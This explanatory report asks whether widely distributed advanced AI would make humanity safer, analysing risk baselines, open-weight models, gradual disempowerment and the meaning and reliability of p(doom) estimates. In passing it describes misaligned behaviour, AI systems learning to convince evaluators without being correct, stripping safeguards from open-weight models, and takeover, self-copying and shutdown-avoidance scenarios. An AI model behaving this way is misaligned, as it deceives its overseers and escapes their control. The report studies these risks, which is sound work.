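# Would Widely Distributed Advanced AI Make Humanity Safer Than a World Without It?

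## What exactly is being compared?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that ordinarily require human intelligence, such as writing a computer program or answering a medical question. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field to which over 100 experts contributed, reports that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. It also reports that experts disagree widely about whether later systems could escape human control. Some think they could, with results as bad as human extinction. Others find this implausible, either because they think AI will never have the necessary abilities or because they expect people to notice dangerous behaviour and stop it in time.

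Most of that argument concerns how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Whether humanity would be safer without AI also depends on other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, which AI might increase or reduce. Nobody can answer the question without specifying the two worlds being compared. That means saying who controls the AI in one, and whether "without AI" in the other means that it was never invented, is stopped now, or is delayed for a few decades.

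### The basic terms

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work, including research. A system would qualify if it could run a drug research programme as well as a good laboratory head, from the first hypothesis to the design of the trials, and do equally well at tax law and bridge design. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for something close to this. The definition includes the word "most" because AI systems can be much better at some tasks than others. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading systems could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but still had trouble counting the objects in a picture. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans.

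A global catastrophe seriously damages human well-being across the world, but humanity may recover from it. The world recovered from the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed perhaps 3 to 6% of everyone alive. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. An asteroid impact like the one that ended the dinosaurs is a clear example. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also counts a permanent dystopia, even though humanity might survive in it.

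"Existential catastrophe" is an imprecise term. The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to, and distinguishes a loss of potential from a loss of expected value. Suppose humanity survives an upheaval with all its resources and freedoms, but its politics are so damaged that it will probably waste them. Its potential is intact, because it could still achieve everything it could before, but the expected value of its future has fallen sharply. Whether this counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition, and people who choose different definitions will give different probabilities even if they agree on every fact.

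Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future, whether or not anyone dies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen through the economy. People in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work. In the United States, payments for labour have made up around 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that share could fall towards zero, and production would no longer have to follow what people want. In the milder scenario, people stay rich on dividends or state payments, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions and growth shifts towards things of no use to humans. In the harsher one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford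 necessities in an economy that looks wealthy. The paper counts even the milder scenario as an enormous loss of human potential, so on this view an existential catastrophe need not kill anyone.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues give a small, harmless example in which researchers trained an AI agent (a program that acts by itself towards a goal) to collect a coin that stayed in the same place throughout training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to reach that location, which looked the same as collecting the coin during training. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly.

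Misuse differs from misalignment because a system that helps a terrorist make a pathogen is doing what its user wants. Hendrycks and colleagues sort the sources of AI catastrophe into malicious use, competitive races, accidents in the organisations that build AI, and rogue AI. Misalignment belongs mainly under rogue AI, so solving it completely would still leave much of the danger. Giving everyone advanced AI could therefore be dangerous even if the AI were perfectly aligned.

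### Access and control

"Widely distributed AI" can mean that many people have access to AI systems or that many people control them. Access means being able to use a system, while control means being able to decide what developers train it to do, who may use it and when it stops. A billion people may talk to the same model every day while one company controls it and can change its behaviour overnight, shut out a country or withdraw it altogether.

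Bengio and colleagues place the ways of releasing a model on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, people use it through an app, programmers build it into their own software, or customers fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. In all these cases, the company can still cut off anyone's access. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and whoever holds a copy controls it.

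Anyone who holds a copy of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards by training it a little further. Nobody can recall the copies, because a hosting site can delete its own file but not the ones on private disks. A company that runs its own model can fix a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a fixed version and hope that people switch to it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of such models as a shared international concern because one release permanently spreads the risk across borders.

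However, someone who downloads a model controls only that copy and has no say over the next one, and training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. If developers stopped publishing weights, the downloaders' share of control would shrink as newer closed models pulled ahead. Bengio and colleagues estimated that in early 2026 the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones.

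An AI system may also be under nobody's control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A company may own a system and pay to run it but still be unable to stop it.

### Four worlds

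Sorting by control, and not by access, gives four worlds:

- **No advanced AI.** Humanity faces its other dangers with the tools it has.
- **Widely held AI.** Very many people and organisations have advanced AI, and each controls the system it uses.
- **AI held by a few.** A handful of companies, governments or individuals decide what advanced AI does, however many customers they serve.
- **AI outside human control.** No person or group can redirect or stop the systems that matter.

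Even if a billion people subscribe to one company's model, only a few people control it. Real arrangements mix concentrated and distributed control. Today, for example, people use both closed and open-weight models.

If humans keep control of AI, the kind of danger they face depends on how many of them share that control. The online textbook AI Safety Book describes a tradeoff. The more people have powerful AI, the more likely it is that one of them will use it to do harm, but a small group with tight control can lock in its own values at everyone else's expense. OpenAI's founders, who argued in 2015 for spreading AI widely, worried more about the small group.

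People can lose control of widely held AI suddenly, if one user among millions releases an agent that nobody can stop. They can also lose it slowly, without malice or an accident. A firm that lets AI systems choose its suppliers and investments will decide faster than a rival whose managers check everything, so the rival copies it or goes out of business. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to reach governments and culture. A state that comes to rely on taxes on AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens, and politics then stops correcting what has gone wrong in the economy. Humanity as a whole is then no longer in control, even though every owner may still be able to switch off their own system.

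*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios like this slow route for assuming that progress in AI continues without interruption. That is a reasonable objection to a forecast, but it has less force in a comparison that already supposes advanced AI, because most of that progress would already have happened.

AI held by a few can lead to the same outcome in fewer steps. If one developer is far ahead, a single misaligned system there may be enough, because no rival has a system strong enough to resist it. *AI Safety Book* uses the term "AI singleton" for an AI with decisive and lasting power over all other AIs and all humans. It lists a monopoly over AI development and a very fast rise in AI's abilities among the factors that make one more likely. The people in charge may also gradually give up their oversight. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety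 Research Priorities*, developers already use AI systems to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work.

### Three baselines

This report compares a world with advanced AI to a baseline world without it. The philosopher Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that no baseline is free of risk. There are at least three possible baselines, and they differ considerably.

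In a history where nobody ever builds AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology still develop, but without AI to help either poisoners or vaccine researchers. This baseline is useful for thinking about what AI has changed. Nobody can choose it now, because hundreds of millions of people use AI and open-weight models are stored on private disks around the world.

Governments could at least try to halt AI at today's level, but this would not bring back the world before AI. People would keep the systems they have and go on finding new uses for them, good and bad. Bostrom warns that a pause lengthens the world's exposure to dangers from existing AI, which stronger AI might have helped to contain. What counts as "today's level" also depends on the date, since a halt in 2023 would have left people with far weaker systems than a halt in late 2026.

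Delaying advanced AI by some decades means living with the dangers of waiting and then with the danger of its arrival. That later danger may be smaller if safety researchers have used the time well, but it may also be larger. Bostrom worries, for example, that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so that AI would leap ahead when the pause ended and society would have had no practice with the stages in between.

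A halt and a delay can be hard to tell apart even in a written proposal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they want a treaty of unlimited duration. But as Bostrom notes, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long wait.

### Transition risk, background hazard and net risk

Some writers compare building AI to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to surgery for severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient has a small but slowly rising chance of dying each day. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of life in better health.

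The operation corresponds to transition risk (x), the one-off probability of catastrophe from introducing advanced AI. The disease corresponds to background hazard, the yearly probability of catastrophe from remaining in a given state of the world, written h0 for the state before advanced AI arrives and h1 for the state after. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, traces the distinction to Bostrom's earlier book *Superintelligence*. It gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it can happen. A background hazard of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century, because the chance of escaping catastrophe every year is 0.999^100, or roughly 0.905. Transition risk does not build up in this way. Waiting does not in itself change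 it, though what people do while they wait may.

In the medical analogy, much of the "disease" in Bostrom's own timing models is ordinary mortality, the 170,000 people who die every day of illness, ageing and other causes. Humanity as a species survives those deaths, so its background hazard is a different number and has to be estimated from different evidence. Bostrom also allows that the launch may be a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single operation, in which case much of AI's danger could recur year after year. The chance that somebody misuses an open-weight model this year belongs in h1, as does the slow erosion of human influence. People who want advanced AI in many hands are betting that h1 will be well below h0.

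Put together, these quantities give the net risk of advanced AI:

net risk = P(catastrophe | advanced AI) − P(catastrophe | baseline)

P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given". Both probabilities must cover the same kind of catastrophe over the same span of years. The probability with advanced AI depends on x and h1. If the baseline is a world without AI, or one where AI is halted, the probability depends only on h0, which will differ between the two. If the baseline is a delay, the probability also depends on a later x and the h1 that follows it. If net risk is negative, advanced AI makes humanity safer.

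Some invented numbers illustrate how much the answer depends on the baseline. Suppose widely held advanced AI, built now, brings a 12% chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Suppose also that the chance would be 10% if nobody had ever built AI, 15% if AI stays at today's level (with existing systems in criminal hands and nothing stronger to help the defenders), and 8% if the world waits thirty years and uses the time well.

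| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Risk with advanced AI | Net risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI never built | 10% | 12% | +2 points |
| AI halted at today's level | 15% | 12% | −3 points |
| AI delayed by thirty years | 8% | 12% | +4 points |

On these figures, advanced AI is safer than a halt but not safer than the other two baselines. The answer depends just as much on who controls the AI. If a different distribution of control raised the 12% to 16%, advanced AI would be more dangerous than all three baselines, and if it lowered the figure to 7%, AI would be safer than all three.

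## What does a personal probability of catastrophe mean?

The percentages in that table are made up, but people who work on AI quote figures like them seriously. Each figure they quote is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly one person believes that something will happen. They can't get it by counting past outcomes, because nobody has watched many civilisations build advanced AI.

### Degrees of belief

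An online explainer, *What is "p(doom)"?*, compares a personal probability of catastrophe to a guess about a sports match. Someone who gives a team a 20% chance of winning might bet on it at odds of 4 to 1, even if the two sides have never met. A fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the team wins would then be 20p, or 10p for someone who puts the chance at 10%. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of a loss at 20% should be willing to pay about twice as much for insurance as someone who puts it at 10%.

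These beliefs are personal, but they still have to be coherent, meaning consistent with one another. The chance of an AI takeover that kills most people cannot be higher than the chance of an AI takeover of any kind. Suppose someone puts the first at 20% and the second at only 15%. A bookmaker can sell them a ticket for 20p that pays £1 if a deadly takeover happens, and buy from them a ticket for 15p that pays £1 if any takeover happens. The bookmaker is then 5p ahead, and whenever the ticket he sold pays out, so does the one he bought, so the other person loses at least 5p whatever happens.

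Coherence cannot settle whether to believe 10% or 20%, because either can belong to a coherent set. For that, forecasters keep score. One common rule, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and penalises a forecast p as follows:

penalty = (p − outcome)²

A forecast of 20% receives a penalty of 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. For a forecast of 10%, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.01. Someone who believes 20% should expect an average penalty of 0.16 for saying so (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04) and 0.17 for saying 10%. Honesty therefore lowers the average penalty, but only by 0.01, and it takes a long run of forecasts to tell which of two people has the more accurate probabilities.

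There is no long run after human extinction, and anyone who bet on it and won could not collect. A reader commenting on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, an essay by King (2024), adds that the incentives are the reverse of a gambler's, because people who think the danger is underrated do not expect to be around if they are right, and they are asking for resources now. To get round this, the sceptic could pay at once and the pessimist could repay a larger sum later if the world is still there. But the terms would then depend on interest rates and on whether the pessimist is likely to repay, as well as on their beliefs about AI.

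A bet on catastrophe might be impossible to settle even if there were survivors. Greaves imagines a totalitarian government that has used AI to make its rule permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else rationally keeps hoping that the resistance will win, so a bet on whether humanity had lost its future would never be settled.

### From a forum comment to a newspaper question

The programmer Tim Tyler probably coined "p(doom)" in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong in May 2009. He was writing about the end of the world in general, not about AI. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated its probability, and suspected they wanted attention. The term seems to have been rare for the next twelve years, until AI safety researchers began to use it in online discussions.

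The term "p(doom)" became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI had released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had begun to warn publicly about the dangers of AI. Journalists and podcast hosts began asking people in the field for their p(doom), and the answers were compiled into lists. By then "doom" usually meant a catastrophe caused by AI, although King found that people still used it for nuclear war and climate change.

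### What a bare number leaves open

A researcher's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe is unclear unless we know what the researcher counts as a catastrophe. Barnard points out in *Taboo P(doom)* that two people can give the same figure when one means that everybody dies and the other means that humanity misses out on 99.99% of the value it could have achieved, while everyone alive has a very good life. Policies that prevent one of these outcomes may do nothing about the other.

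"Existential catastrophe" is a more careful term, but its definition is also disputed. Greaves shows that it can't simply mean extinction, because humanity will die out eventually anyway, at the latest when the universe runs down. At most, *premature* extinction counts. Defining it as the loss of humanity's potential also fails if potential means the best future that is still possible. A worldwide dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown leaves that future possible, but almost everyone would call it a catastrophe.

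She herself prefers to define a catastrophe as any event that removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where 100% is the loss from immediate, painless extinction. She suggests a threshold of 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. More futures count as catastrophes under the lower threshold.

People's estimates also cover different time spans. King lists "within 5–10 years" and "within 80–200 years" among the meanings in use, and says that the podcaster Lex Fridman seems to mean "ever". Someone can consistently give a very low probability by 2030 and a high one by 2100 if they think that today's language models will never become advanced AI, but that some later kind of system will and will be hard to control.

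It matters just as much whether the estimate assumes that advanced AI gets built. If somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds it this century, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, their overall figure is 10%. They could truthfully give either 20% or 10% as their "p(doom)". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute, gives a 50% chance of catastrophe if someone creates superintelligence. His estimate doesn't include how likely he thinks it is that someone will.

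A personal probability of catastrophe also depends on unstated assumptions about what people will do to prevent it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at the US AI Safety Institute, estimated a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over, allowing for people's efforts to prevent it. With no effort, he thought the chance would be more like 50%. He added that "no effort" is hard to define, since a company that wants its product to behave well is already making some.

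The figure may cover only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, or also those caused by people who use AI to do harm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson includes every way humans might doom themselves in which AI plays a causal part.

Finally, a speaker may base a probability only on their own view or adjust it for what other people think. *P(doom)*, Wikipedia's article on the term, lists both kinds of estimate for Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. His independent impression is above 50%, and his all-things-considered estimate is 10–20%. These are consistent, because a person can find an argument convincing and still take into account that many able people do not.

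The gap can be even wider. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forum writer describes assigning probabilities to eleven claims about why AI might not end in disaster and using them to calculate an "inside view" of about 37.5%. This seemed far too high to the writer, who lowered it to 3.38% to account for possible biases and for things the calculation had left out. The figure in the title came a year later. Averaging the two kinds of estimate together is a mistake. If ten people have each lowered their estimate because most experts are less worried than they are, the average counts those experts' views ten times.

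### Christiano's figures

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets out guesses Christiano published in April 2023, which separate several of these meanings. He gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete.

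These numbers overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. The 22% consists of the 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by the still smarter systems which those build in turn. Of the 20% for mass death, 11 points come from takeovers and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism during a period of rapid change. The 46% includes everything in the other two figures. Splitting it into parts that do not overlap gives:

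| Outcome | Probability | Part of the 22% (takeover)? | Part of the 20% (mass death)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die within ten years | 11% | Yes | Yes |
| AI takes over and most people are still alive after ten years | 11% | Yes | No |
| No takeover, but most people die within ten years | 9% | No | Yes |
| Neither, but the future is irreversibly damaged | 15% | No | No |
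| **Total** | **46%** | **22%** | **20%** |

The 15% in the fourth row is 46% minus the other rows. It is as large as Christiano's figure for a takeover by AI that humans build, though it covers only outcomes without an AI takeover. The second row is based on an assumption Christiano roughly shares, that any takeover would almost certainly come within ten years of powerful AI.

His p(doom) is therefore 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the question. He warned readers not to take any of these numbers too seriously, and only the 15% estimate had much to do with his day job. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new, and he advised treating the percentages as having half a significant figure.

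### What happens in the lists

A list has room for only one figure per person, and the article *P(doom)* gives Christiano's as 50%. By November 2026 the article had a footnote with more detail, but it gave about 20% as his probability of "human extinction". Christiano had given that figure for most humans dying, and he has said that by "most" he meant more than half.

Bengio's entry changed more. In March 2026 it was 50%, and by November it was 20%. His opinion had not moved between the two dates, because both entries go back to the same interview, in July 2023. Bengio had said there that he got "around, like, 20 per cent". Among the things he had considered was a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and somebody seems to have taken that ingredient for the result. (He also put the chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at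 above 50%. Multiplying the two gives more than 25%, so he must have allowed for something else as well.)

Other entries have similar problems. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was listed at 50% in March and at 10–90% in November. The later entry comes from a passage in which he supposed that transformative AI would arrive very soon and said he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of a takeover below 10% or above 90%. He was commenting on overconfidence rather than giving an estimate. The 5–50% listed for Shane Legg of Google DeepMind comes from a 2011 interview, but the November list dates it to May 2025, when an editor looked the interview up.

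### Gross and net

Even a carefully defined p(doom) does not subtract the risk of catastrophe that humanity would face without AI, so two people with the same p(doom) can disagree about whether AI makes humanity safer. Both might put the chance of catastrophe this century at 20% with advanced AI. If one of them thinks the chance would be 15% without it, then by that person's estimates AI adds 5 percentage points of risk. If the other thinks it would be 25%, AI reduces the risk by 5 points, and that person should want it built on safety grounds.

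A p(doom) usually counts only the catastrophes that AI causes, so it shouldn't be compared with the risk from all causes in a world without AI. The comparison has to include every cause in both worlds. Suppose AI has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe but lowers the chance of all other catastrophes from 15% to 8%, perhaps through better vaccines. If the two kinds never coincide, the total risk with AI is 20%, which is 5 points higher than without it. Comparing the 12% p(doom) with the 15% risk without AI would wrongly make AI look 3 points safer.

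Christiano's 9% for deaths without a takeover has the opposite problem. Some of the wars it counts might have broken out even without AI, and those should not count against AI.

### Observing a world without AI, or bringing one about

The probability of catastrophe given that nobody builds AI is the wrong measure of the risk without AI. One reason nobody might build it is that a nuclear war has destroyed the chip factories, so learning that there is no AI in 2100 would be evidence that a catastrophe had happened.

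Take a thousand equally likely futures, again with invented numbers:

| What happens | Futures | Catastrophes if there is no AI |
|---|---|---|
| War or plague puts an end to AI development | 50 | 50 |
| Governments agree not to build advanced AI | 50 | 5 |
| Somebody builds it | 900 | 95, if someone had prevented it |

Advanced AI is absent from 100 of these futures, and 55 of those contain a catastrophe, so the probability of catastrophe *given* that there is no AI is 55%. But if someone prevented AI in all thousand futures, there would be 50 + 5 + 95 = 150 catastrophes, a probability of 15%. If the risk with AI is 20%, then AI raises the risk by 5 percentage points. Using the 55% instead of the 15% would wrongly suggest that AI lowers the risk by 35 points.

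The 55% answers a question about observing, and the 15% answers one about intervening. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation "do(...)" for interventions, and with it the formula for net risk becomes:

net risk = P(catastrophe | do(build AI)) − P(catastrophe | do(prevent AI))

The risk of catastrophe in a world with AI needs the same care. If someone builds AI, then no earlier war prevented it, so the existence of AI is slight evidence that other risks are lower.

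Greaves meets the same problem when she defines existential catastrophe. In her example of a secret dictatorship, the public might one day discover that the government's rule is permanent. The discovery would be very strong evidence of a catastrophe that happened earlier, when the dictators took over. Ordinary conditional probability does not distinguish evidence of a catastrophe from the catastrophe itself. Greaves prefers an operation called counterfactual imaging, which replaces each possible world where an event does not happen with the world that would have resulted if it had. She does not apply it to a world without AI, but it suits that case. Each of the 900 futures with AI becomes the future that would have followed if somebody had stopped AI, and the wars stay in the futures that already had them.

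The intervention also has to be specific. Preventing AI through a treaty that every major power wants is different from preventing it by threatening to bomb data centres, which could itself start a war. Using "no AI" as a baseline without specifying how AI was prevented leaves out that danger.

### Should people stop using the term?

King thinks people should stop using the term "p(doom)" because it is ambiguous and persuades nobody. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, and if the claim is strange as well, they reject both and dismiss the number as made up. Campaigners warned the world about nuclear war and climate change without putting percentages at the centre of the argument. A high p(doom) has also become a way to show membership of a group, which gives people a reason unrelated to evidence to report one. King would name the exact event when talking to people who are used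 to probability, and tell everyone else in ordinary words that AI is risky. One of his readers adds that quoting a p(doom) makes the risk sound fixed, when it depends on what people decide to do.

Yudkowsky also dislikes the term, though the lists put his estimate above 95%. He thinks that forcing a vague intuition into a number may distort it, and would rather ask people for the minimum policy they believe would prevent extinction. Their answers do help show how they think AI works. But the question does not specify whose policy, and hardly any policy would prevent extinction for certain, so people must still use probabilities to decide whether a remaining risk of 10%, or 1%, is acceptable.

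Describing the risk in words alone also causes problems. *What is "p(doom)"?* notes that "I'm optimistic" may mean a risk below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. Rough figures can also reveal disagreements too large to be explained by differing definitions. In a debate on AI policy, the physicist Max Tegmark gave a p(doom) of more than 90%, while Dean Ball gave one of less than 0.1%.

The better defence of numbers is that they are useful in planning. A risk researcher quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that p(doom) matters only in relation to particular decisions. The first step is to find the probability at which a decision would change, since people who think the risk is higher will accept larger sacrifices to reduce it. If a government would act at a 2% risk and every serious estimate lies between 5% and 50%, it doesn't need to settle on one estimate.

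This supports King's advice to name the event more than it supports using the term. A planner deciding about open-weight models could use two estimates of the chance that more than half of all people die within ten years, one if a developer publishes the weights of an advanced AI and one if the developer keeps them private. Both would be very rough, but the planner could at least compare them.

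## How are these probabilities estimated, and how reliable are they?

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they have polled AI scientists, held contests among skilled forecasters, had sceptics debate people who are worried, and broken the path to catastrophe into steps. The estimates range from far below 1% to above 50%, and they depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

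### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. Nearly all of them got one of three questions, chosen at random, about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In another question, respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad.

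| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if machines surpass people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

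The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high figures. At least half of those who were asked the 100-year version of the question said 5% or less, but the mean was 14.4%.

Human extinction caused by an inability to control AI systems is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the outcome in the first row. Yet the mean for the question about losing control is about three points higher. Chance would rarely produce such a gap in samples this large, and the 2022 survey had a similar one. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. The mention of lost control may have made extinction easier to imagine by giving people a concrete story. In the last row, the mean falls to 9%, although assuming that very capable AI exists should, if anything, raise the risk. People may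 have given more moderate answers because they had to leave room for good outcomes.

Wording can affect estimates far more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates gave answers nearly a million times apart, depending on how the question was asked. Those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave much lower figures. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to asking about extinction this way at all.

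Another worry is that only people who already feared extinction answered the questions about it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method, and the 2023 numbers support that defence, because the three extinction questions drew 2,637 answers from the survey's 2,778 participants. However, only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the survey, and they may differ from those who didn't.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the next round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump like this when a small share of them change their minds. Across all three wordings,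 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The response rate fell to 10%, and the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences.

Who is asked can affect an estimate more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that audience members at a Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% when asked an adapted version of the general question before the event began. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential risk communities answered a similar question, and their median was 25%. The people in this second group have thought about the subject more than most, but many of them chose their careers because they thought the risk was high. However, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that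 many skilled AI researchers know little about the basic ideas of AI safety, so it is hard to say whose opinion counts as expert.

Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates of this risk from 241 language models made by 33 developers. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among humans. But the models learned from much the same human writing, so their answers are far from independent.

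Some researchers try to get more careful answers through a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave each kind more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even assuming that people take practical precautions. The risks overlap, but if they were independent and each had a chance of exactly 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be 71%. The list includes environmental harm and unemployment, so "catastrophic" here need not mean anything close to extinction.

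### Tournaments and expert panels

Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong, so the Forecasting Research Institute offered prizes in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI and other global dangers. They made forecasts alone, discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then joined mixed teams in which each side tried to persuade the other. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

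| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. The experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Individual answers differed far more. The middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero.

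The superforecasters' record is limited evidence that their forecasts for 2100 are reliable, because it comes from questions that resolve within months or a few years. No one can yet score a forecast for 2100, so the organisers also gave prizes for predicting what other participants would say. This rewards a good sense of other people's opinions more than knowledge of AI. The discussions were also uneven, and one participant complained that only about a third of their group took part.

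The institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers from May and June 2026. The panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The definition of catastrophe was again the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI causes one:

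| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A single overall figure would also require a probability for each scenario. The panel's first report gave slow progress a 28% chance. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the panel, pointed out that participants had estimated the chance that this scenario would match reality better than the other scenarios would. The institute agreed to correct the wording. A future that fits none of the scenarios well still counts towards whichever is closest.

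The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They put the chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 62%. The superforecasters put it at 70%, and the public at 35%. The superforecasters therefore think AI is likely to cause serious harm, but they doubt that the harm will reach a tenth of humanity. Some panel members expected that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before the harm grew that large.

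### Pairing sceptics with the concerned

In 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, most of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. They spent weeks reading, exchanging arguments and looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the median sceptic still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 0.1%, while the median concerned participant put it at about 20%.

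Each side could state the other's case, so misunderstanding explained little of this gap. Their expectations for the next few years were also fairly similar. They disagreed more about what happens after that, and about which kind of argument deserves weight. The concerned participants found it plausible on theoretical grounds that humans would lose control of something smarter than themselves. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly and that such a large claim needs strong evidence. The two sides were closer when asked about the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned participants giving 40%.

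The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the strongest was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI models) or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Theory mostly did not persuade the sceptics, but they said a real demonstration would change their estimates.

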